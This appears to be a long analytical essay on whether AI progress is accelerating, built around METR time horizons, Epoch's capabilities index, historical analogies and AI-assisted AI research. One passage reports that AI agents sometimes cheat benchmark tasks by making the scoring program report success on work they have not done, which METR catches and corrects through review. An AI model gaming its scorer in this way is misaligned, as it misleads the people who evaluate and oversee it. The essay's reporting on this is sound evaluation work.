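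A continuous path may also be very long. *AI is Racing Forward*, from the AI newsletter Second Thoughts, compares AI in late 2024 to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. It also imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, then gymnastics, swimming and climbing. The robot seems about to win everything, until somebody notices that it has never entered an event with an opponent or a teammate and can't react to either. Similarly, researchers test AI on the bar exam because that is easier to score than practising law, and tasks that are easy to score are also the easiest to train on. One reader replied that several of the newsletter's examples of things AI couldn't do, such as reminiscing with an old friend, depended more on access than ability. A chatbot with the friends' messages and photographs might do this quite well.

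Premise 1 is easier to judge one fault at a time. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and people once argued that it could therefore never solve a problem with many steps. Reasoning models largely got around this by writing out the steps, so that fault belonged to an early stage of the technology. Every generation of models so far has also invented facts, though at falling rates on some tests, and it's much less clear whether that fault belongs to an early stage too.

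### Endpoints and measures

Hardly anyone denies premise 2 outright, because ChatGPT's successors are plainly better than the original. But the size of the improvement depends on which dates one compares. From March 2023 to late 2024, critics could point to a long period without a clear advance on GPT-4. In early 2025, Carlini found GPT-4.5 only slightly better than GPT-4 on essentially every benchmark. Comparing ChatGPT in 2022 with the agents of 2026 shows an enormous improvement, though that period includes the same flat stretch.

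Shumer's account of the METR figures is inconsistent. If the time horizon grew from ten minutes to five hours in a year, it doubled nearly five times, or about once every two and a half months, but the same passage gives a doubling time of seven months. The discrepancy probably comes from the starting point. Ten minutes fits the models of mid-2024, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, already had a horizon of about an hour. Growth from one hour in February to five in November 2025 gives a doubling time of about four months, which is still fast but much slower than two and a half.

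The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, complains in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* that Shumer doesn't mention that METR's headline figure is based on a 50 percent success rate, or that its tasks are only about coding. He adds that no system can do every five-hour task that people can do without error. Fox's answer to the complaint about success rates, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, is that requiring 80 percent success shortens the horizons but the curve is still exponential.

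Both are right, and a little arithmetic shows how. If a stricter measure makes every horizon *k* times shorter, the doubling time stays the same, and the model reaches any given target later by

delay = doubling time × log₂ k

METR found that workers who knew a project well finished its tasks 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders did. If AI has to match the experienced workers, an 18-fold gap adds 4.2 doublings, or about 29 months at seven months each. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* combines this adjustment with a requirement of 80 percent success and gets a delay of over three years. A commenter there objected that the factor should shrink for long tasks, because someone with a month's work ahead has time to learn the context, and thought one extra doubling would be closer to right. A stricter standard delays the date at which AI reaches a given task length, often by years, but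 it changes the growth rate only if the gap between easy and strict measures widens as models improve.

Shumer also cites his own experience of describing an app to the AI, leaving for four hours and returning to finished work. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, calls this evidence almost entirely personal. People can also misjudge such experiences, as Marcus shows by citing another METR study, which found that programmers can believe AI has sped them up when it has slowed them down. Marcus does grant that by early 2026 the newest systems could be left to work alone for longer. But he quotes a programmer who said that this sometimes gave the right answer, and that it made the systems more dangerous, because people trust what looks right.

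### Growth that levels off

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) states premise 3 conditionally, predicting that AI systems will carry out month-long projects on their own if the trend of the past six years continues to the end of the decade. Shumer omits this condition when he writes that "the trajectory only goes one direction". *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* warns about such curves by reproducing a joke graph from The Economist that extrapolates from past razors to predict when the first 14-blade razor will arrive.

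Many quantities that begin by growing exponentially end up following an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. If *K* is the ceiling and *A* the present level, then

growth rate = r × (1 − A/K)

where *r* is the growth rate at the start. At a hundredth of the ceiling, growth is still 99 percent as fast as at the start, and at a tenth it is 90 percent as fast. With noisy measurements nobody could tell such a curve from an exponential until it was quite near the ceiling. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence that no ceiling exists. Shumer compares early 2026 with the first weeks of Covid, and epidemics follow just this pattern. Infections double every few days, then slow as people change their behaviour or become immune.

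Carlini lists several things that could limit how far language models improve, including training data, computing power and money. Money is the easiest to check. By his rough figures, the most expensive training run cost some tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and tens of millions five years later, a thousandfold rise. Another such rise would bring the cost to tens of billions, which a few companies might just manage. A third would bring it to tens of trillions, about the yearly output of the United States. Spending can't keep growing at that rate for more than a few years, so eventually progress must come from something other than higher spending, or slow down.

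Electricity gives a similar result. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. After nine yearly doublings, it would draw about 500 gigawatts, more than the average consumption of the United States. Long before then, the developer would have to wait for power stations and grid connections, which take years to build.

The supply of human text is also finite, though Carlini didn't expect it to run out within a few years. Text generated by models can partly replace it. To make the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek had an earlier model attempt hard problems and trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer. This method produces new training data as long as there are problems whose answers a computer can check.

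Defenders of premise 3 can say that engineers have often replaced one method with another before the first ran out. Nobody could have packed a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, but transistors made that unnecessary. Reasoning models arrived just as critics were saying that language models had stopped improving. But Second Thoughts points out that one of those models, OpenAI's o1, came from a new way of training models rather than from making them larger, and argues that further progress may require several more inventions of that kind. One can forecast spending on chips from a company's building plans, but not when new ideas will arrive. Premise 3 is thus fairly safe for a year or two, while the money and the current methods last, and is a guess after that.

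### Why the rate itself might rise

One of the two main reasons to expect acceleration is that AI helps to build AI. Carlini compares this to Moore's law, the long trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Better chips allowed better design tools, which engineers used to make better chips. As evidence that AI now plays a similar role, Shumer cites OpenAI's statement that its engineers used GPT-5.3 Codex to debug the model's own training, as @IT reports.

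But feedback does not always produce acceleration. Chipmaking had this feedback for decades, yet the doubling time in Moore's law stayed roughly constant because each generation of chips was harder to make than the last. AI research will speed up only if the help from AI grows faster than the problems get harder. In late 2024, Second Thoughts argued that AI was still several breakthroughs away from leading its own improvement, because that would take the kind of insight that had so far come only from people.

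The other reason comes from a comment on the Alignment Forum post *METR*, which suggests that a worker needs many new skills to go from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, but few to go from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. If models acquire skills at a constant rate, their time horizons should grow faster and faster. The comment also warns that growth in computing power and data will slow, which would have the opposite effect.

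*METR Time Horizons* reports that the measured doubling time has shortened since 2024. This could mean that the growth rate rose once to a new constant level, or that it keeps rising. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that a plain exponential still fitted the data quite well. It predicted that shrinking doubling times would eventually matter a great deal, but probably not before models could do month-long tasks with 80 percent success.

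### The interests of those who make the argument

Shumer runs a company that sells an AI writing assistant, and in his essay he tells readers to buy a subscription to an AI model and to follow him on X for advice on which model is best. He supports his forecast by citing one from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The newsletter Creative Good mocks this as an AI chief executive quoting another AI chief executive. Marcus adds that Shumer once made large claims about his own model that others couldn't reproduce.

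Having an interest in a conclusion is a reason for others to check the evidence, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. People with the opposite interest make parts of the same argument. Hinton gave up his job to warn about the technology, and Soares and Yudkowsky want governments to take aggressive action against it. Critics of the argument also have interests, at least in not being shown to have been wrong for years.

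The objection is strongest where outsiders can't check the evidence. Premise 2 hardly depends on trusting a chief executive, because anyone can compare two public models. Premise 4 relies more than the other premises on evidence of how much AI speeds up research inside AI companies. That is much harder to verify, and the evidence comes mostly from the companies, which need investors to believe in rapid progress.

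### Chess programs, airliners and self-driving cars

Predictions about computer chess are an earlier test of this kind of argument. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They had almost no record of play to extrapolate from, and were wrong by three decades. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from the past improvement of chess programs and predicted that one would beat the best human players by 2000. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

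Exponential growth in computing power explains Kurzweil's trend, a steady rise in chess ratings. A chess program tries out moves and replies, and looking ahead by one more move by either player meant examining roughly six times as many positions. Around 1980, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs found that each such step added something like 200 rating points, with smaller gains at greater depths. If computers double in speed every two years, a sixfold gain takes about five years, so hardware alone should have added around 40 points a year. This constant yearly gain could be projected forward, as Hinton would later propose doing for AI. Chess also supports Dreyfus, because the machine that beat Kasparov could only play chess.

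Airliner speeds rose quickly and then levelled off. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 300 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, at about 900. If speed had risen by the same amount over the next 22 years, airliners would have reached 1,500 kilometres an hour in 1980, or 2,700 if it had tripled again. They still cruise at about 900, because air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound and flying faster than sound burns a lot of fuel. Concorde carried passengers at over 2,100 kilometres an hour from 1976, but airlines flew only 14 of them. Most passengers preferred cheaper tickets, so progress continued in fuel use, range and safety.

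Self-driving cars have spread slowly, though the crude early versions seemed to be improving at an accelerating pace. In a 2004 desert race organised by DARPA, the American military research agency, the best vehicle covered about 12 kilometres of a roughly 230-kilometre course. The next year, five vehicles finished a 212-kilometre course. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be riding in such cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Driverless taxis have since spread to other cities, but most places still have none.

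The races tested whether a car could finish a course, but the public needed cars that almost never fail. About one person dies on American roads for every 130 million kilometres driven. A car that fails badly once in 130 kilometres must halve its failure rate 20 times, a millionfold improvement, to fail once in 130 million. At one halving a year, that takes 20 years, even with rapid progress throughout. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* attributes the delay mainly to institutions, regulation and law, which seems to underrate how hard those 20 halvings are. Language models face a milder version of the problem. A model that succeeds half the time must halve its failure rate nine times to fail only once in a thousand attempts.

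Carlini contrasts Moore's law with the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget rose tenfold in the three years after 1958 and about fourfold in the next four. Someone who extrapolated from this growth in the mid-1960s could reasonably have expected bases on the Moon. Five years later the share had halved, and it never recovered, because Moon landings brought in no money and the country had already achieved its political aim.

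Extrapolation held for chess programs and chips because people kept paying for each step. Chess programmers were also lucky that others paid for faster computers. In both cases, the measured quantity was also the one that mattered, or close to it. A chess rating reflects games won, and more transistors on a chip made nearly every program run better. By contrast, airline passengers cared less about speed than price, and the desert races provided little evidence about rare failures. Progress in chess programs and chips also continued at a roughly constant rate, so they are precedents for premise 3 but do not support premise 4.

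Programming is the use of language models most like chess, because a computer can run and test the code immediately and companies will pay for better results. Reviewing a contract or diagnosing a patient is more like driving, because no automatic test catches the rare but serious mistakes. Future funding is uncertain. Evans (2026) noted that the four largest platform companies had announced about $650 billion of spending by February 2026, amid worries that the investment would not pay off. Growth rates at fast-growing software companies usually fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles, according to an investor's data quoted in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*. Anthropic's revenue had grown much faster than that pattern would predict. If such growth continues, customers can finance the next models as they financed the next chips. Otherwise, the spending will depend on investors'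 willingness to wait for returns.

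## Whether AI progress is speeding up

The level of AI ability is what systems can do at a given moment. The rate of progress is how fast that level rises, and progress accelerates when the rate itself goes up. METR's time horizon has grown roughly like this:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and D is the doubling time. Taking logarithms gives

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/D

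which is a straight line with slope 1/D. The same growth curves upwards on a graph in minutes, so a rising curve there is no sign of the shrinking doubling time that the crude-but-accelerating argument needs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. The best model's expected horizon one year later depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
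|---|---|
| 207 days (about seven months) | 3.4 hours |
| Four months | 8 hours |
| 89 days | 17 hours |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR measured its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. That is about 3.6 doublings in 346 days, or one every 97 days. METR corrected a statistical mistake between the two measurements, so their methods are not identical, but the uncertainty in the second figure matters more. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At the low end, the doubling time would be about 149 days, which is slower than METR's trend since 2023. At the high end, it would be about 57 days, which is much faster than any trend METR has published. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artifact.

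### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled people to do the task as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a logistic curve then gives the agent's chance of success on a task of a given length. One way to write the curve is

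P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^β)

where T is the time the task takes a person, H is the model's horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, the chance is one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as H. As long as β stays about the same from model to model, the horizons at 50 and 80 percent grow at the same rate, which is roughly what METR finds.

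The horizon averages very uneven results. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's older suite. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates. When METR (2026) replaced its original 170 tasks with the current suite, it published results for fits starting in several different years.

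| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

If the trend became steeper at some point, a line fitted to the whole period averages the slow and fast stretches, and a line that starts later leaves out more of the slow stretch. A speed-up around 2024 would therefore produce the pattern in the table. But a later start leaves fewer models, so one or two unusual ones can change the slope. The 2019 figure for the new suite isn't an independent test either, because METR kept its old estimates for models released before 2023.

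The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. Changing the task suite lowered the estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. This shortened the implied doubling time between the two models from about 188 days to 148. METR thinks the new suite is better, but says the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

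Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another reason for caution in METR's data on 26 AI systems. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

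This may explain part of the speed-up in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and o1, released in December, had one of about 40. Nearly all of that increase falls in the range where longer tasks are barely harder than shorter ones. But the same effect can't explain all of the faster progress, because the horizon also doubled about every four months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are both well past that range.

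### What the horizons leave out

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. By January 2026, METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the lengths of the rest. Once a model can do most of the long tasks, there are too few failures to show where its limit is. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model more capable than Opus 4.6, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which made it harder to tell whether progress was speeding up.

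Estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain even for shorter tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for failed human attempts and for averages based on very few people. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version. An error that makes every task seem twice as long changes H₀ in the growth formula but not the doubling time, D.

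That reasoning fails if the error grows with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, because the data aren't public. If it had, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

AI agents sometimes cheat, for example by making the scoring program report success on a task they haven't done. METR uses software to search for such cases, then has several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. If a model cheats often, its measured time horizon depends partly on how strictly the reviewers judge.

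Critics have also attacked the way METR measures progress. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the quality of the tasks but thought it was a mistake to rank them by how long they take humans. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the people whose times METR used are a small, biased sample. Hardly any of the tasks involve dealing with other people, and only a few carry a penalty for mistakes. METR acknowledges most of this and recommends interpreting a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours. It doesn't publish a horizon for 99 percent success because that would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

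These are good reasons not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do a day and a half of somebody's job. They matter less for the trend if the tasks are unrealistic in the same way throughout.

METR addressed some of the complaints on 20 November 2026 with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

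Most measurements of acceleration rely on tasks that a computer can score, which are also the easiest to train AI on. These measurements could be accurate for programming and still overstate how quickly AI is getting better at choosing a research question.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor instrument for measuring progress over several years. Early models score near zero on a hard one, and later models all score near 100 percent on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks to get around this. It treats them somewhat as examiners treat questions in a school test:

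expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

C is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer searches for the values of C, d and a that best reproduce all the known scores.

Models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be compared through others that were tested on both. Suppose an old model and a middling one were tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one on a hard benchmark. The middling model's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, so the old and new models can be placed on one scale. The numbers on the scale have no natural meaning, so Epoch set them to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

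Epoch found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The faster rate has stayed fairly steady, and in September 2026 Epoch put it at about 14 points a year.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success. Eight points a year would mean a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a doubling every four months. These rates are close to METR's estimate of a seven-month doubling time that became shorter around 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but the two measures aren't fully independent, since they cover many of the same models and both favour tasks that are easy to score.

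### One step up or continuing acceleration?

Evidence up to autumn 2025 fits a single increase in the rate of AI progress better than continuing acceleration. Progress sped up around 2024 on both measures, and on Epoch's index it then continued at the new rate.

The most likely cause of that step is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models. If so, the faster pace may not last. If developers raise the share of training compute used for reinforcement learning from 1 percent to 50 percent, the amount grows fiftyfold on top of any growth in total training compute. After that, it can't grow much faster than the total. Some people who follow METR's data expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

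METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, provided evidence of a second step. METR staff had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

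The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The new rate is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15, close to the rate Epoch found for the whole industry since 2024. If five points still meant one doubling of the time horizon, which nobody has confirmed for models this strong, 29 points a year would mean a doubling about every two months.

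The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for every choice in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other defensible choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later speed, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

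Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. A company that starts behind its rivals can improve unusually fast until it draws level, even if the best models improve at a constant rate. Once it has caught up, this can't explain continued fast progress for long.

METR also included unreleased Anthropic models. An earlier estimate without the newest of these, published with the model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that the public models alone can be read as showing one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate, but thinks the internal models rule out that reading.

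A one-time jump and a faster rate of progress look alike at first but lead to very different futures. If a line of models gains 15 points a year, a jump of 10 points keeps it 10 points above its old path. Doubling the rate instead puts it 15 points above that path after one year and 45 after three. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fits well. With so few models since October 2025, the data can't distinguish this from a doubled rate with no jump.

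Revenue offers a check on AI progress that doesn't rely on benchmarks, but the combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even when each grows at a constant rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the acceleration could come from Anthropic's rising share of the total. If two hypothetical companies start with revenues of 100 and 10 and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, respectively, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

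The evidence therefore supports one general speed-up around 2024 and a probable second one at Anthropic. The evidence for the second is too recent and too dependent on one company's figures to establish that AI progress keeps accelerating.

### AI that helps to build AI

AI helps to build AI, which is one of the main reasons to expect progress to keep speeding up. In the full form of this feedback loop, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system would design and build its successor without people.

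AI companies' own figures suggest that AI already does a good deal of their research. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, though Claude models made the ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

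None of these figures measures how much faster research goes as a result. A threshold in Anthropic's safety policy comes closer. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches it when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation of research could plausibly be the reason. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold.

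METR disagreed in part. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. At the start of November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hadn't seen the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

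### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, with a rough guess of 80 percent. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it lasted.

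By contrast, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find, by Naam's account, that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much is due to AI. The two findings are partly compatible, because training compute is only one input and a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. But if those other inputs explain most of the acceleration, METR's 80 percent must be too high.

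Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a review of an earlier risk report that May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its wording.

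Even an accurate figure of 12 for individual tasks could go with a doubling overall. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With *k* at 12, the overall pace doubles when *s* is about 55 percent. The remaining 45 percent of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next, then takes up most of the time. Even if AI did its share infinitely fast, the overall pace would rise to only about 2.2 times the original. Going faster than that would require using AI for more kinds of work.

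Kwa (2026) tried to infer the effect from code output, using standard economic models. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and isn't wordier, which is a big assumption for AI-written code. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

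Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic cut from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of the report's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. In his statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

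Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, and critics think this weakens it as a check on the company. METR took no payment for the work, but it used free access to Anthropic's models. Its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and this is some evidence in METR's favour.

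### What the loop has to do

A feedback loop can make progress faster without making it accelerate forever. Suppose each unit of progress takes four times as much research effort as the last, and spending on research quadruples every year. Without AI's help, research would produce one unit a year. If each unit also makes AI helpful enough to double researchers' effective effort, spending only has to supply the other doubling, which takes six months. Research then produces a steady two units a year.

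More generally, let *c* be the share of the growth in effort that AI supplies, measured in doublings. In the example, AI supplies one of the two doublings needed, so *c* is one half. Then

pace = 1 / (1 − c)

units a year. With *c* at one half, the pace is 2 and stays there. At 0.8 it is 5, and as *c* approaches 1 it rises without limit. Taken at face value and credited entirely to the loop, METR's doubling would put *c* at one half, and its outer values of 1.3 and 3 would put it at about 0.23 and 0.67.

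A loop of constant strength below 1 therefore raises progress to a new steady pace. For acceleration to continue, *c* has to keep rising. It may rise if AI moves from helping researchers to running whole projects, and METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. It may fall if experiments on expensive chips become the main constraint and AI can't make up for a shortage of them. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would block further progress within twelve months, but it wasn't confident in this because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Forecasts of superintelligence within a year or two depend on the acceleration compounding, which the October figures alone don't show.

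### Success on real work

Naam thinks people on both sides of this dispute rely too much on benchmarks. His evidence comes from the AI companies' records of how their own researchers use AI. He finds that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates that convert index scores into METR horizons give around nine hours, 33 times his figure for OpenAI.

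That gap is less surprising given that OpenAI's researchers know their projects well, while METR's times are for outsiders, who can take 5 to 18 times as long. Adjusting for this would reduce the gap to a factor of less than two if outsiders take 18 times as long, but would leave it at more than six if they take 5 times as long.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He writes that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If that continued, the benchmarks would overstate how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is. It would also be evidence against the feedback loop, which depends on AI getting better at real research.

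But researchers choose which tasks to hand over. When a model improves, they may give it harder and vaguer tasks that would still take them 20 minutes, so the success rate on 20-minute tasks can stay level while the model gets better. A benchmark avoids this by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are less like real work. OpenAI could combine the two approaches by giving its newest model a fixed sample of the real tasks that its researchers handed over in June. This would show whether the slow growth is due to the models or to the choice of tasks, which four months of usage records from one company can't show.

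## The view that language models are limited in kind

Critics who think language models are limited in kind make two sorts of claims. Some are about what the models are, for instance that they don't understand what they write. Others are about what the models won't be able to do, such as carry out a long procedure or learn an unfamiliar game. A test score can refute a claim about ability but not a claim that a model lacks understanding, because a critic can accept any score and still hold that no understanding produced it.

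The philosopher John Searle made this explicit in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese Room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rule books. The answers are flawless, yet Searle held that nothing in the room understands Chinese. If he was right, a chatbot could pass every test without understanding a word. It could also do people's jobs, so his argument gives no reason to expect less of future systems. The crude-but-accelerating argument is weakened only if there is something those systems will be unable to do. Dreyfus named no particular barrier when he alleged a first-step fallacy, but later critics have named several.

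### Text without meaning

A system that learns only from text has no way to learn what the text means, according to Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and communicative intent as what a speaker wants to achieve, which concerns something outside language. Meaning is then a relation

M ⊆ E × I

that is, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent it can evoke. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. During pretraining, a model sees a huge number of expressions and never an intent, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn how the two pair up.

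They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting one speaker's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. Small talk goes well. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for comments, the octopus can send back the kind of praise that usually followed such messages, and she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and can't help.

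Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, however much text it had seen. People always have new things to say, they argue, and it could not memorise a reply to all of them. They put the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and one of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", a task they thought was beyond "any pure LM".

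The arithmetic prediction failed almost at once. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had learned only by predicting text, yet it added two-digit numbers correctly nearly every time after seeing a few examples. Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about bears. Unlike the octopus, which had overheard two people chatting, a language model has read thousands of accounts by people who met bears. A model also doesn't have to memorise replies if it can learn the regularities behind them. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without any information about the board. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered position. Learning to predict sequences can therefore produce an internal model of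 what the sequences describe, at least for a small and orderly world. A defender of the octopus argument can still say that the researchers, not the model, connected the numbers to a real board.

The argument also covers fewer systems than it used to. Bender and Koller apply it to systems trained only to predict strings, and they accept that other data could supply some meaning, such as pictures or a programmer's unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should give. Developers have since trained chatbots on pictures, the results of running programs, and human ratings, which are evidence of what users wanted.

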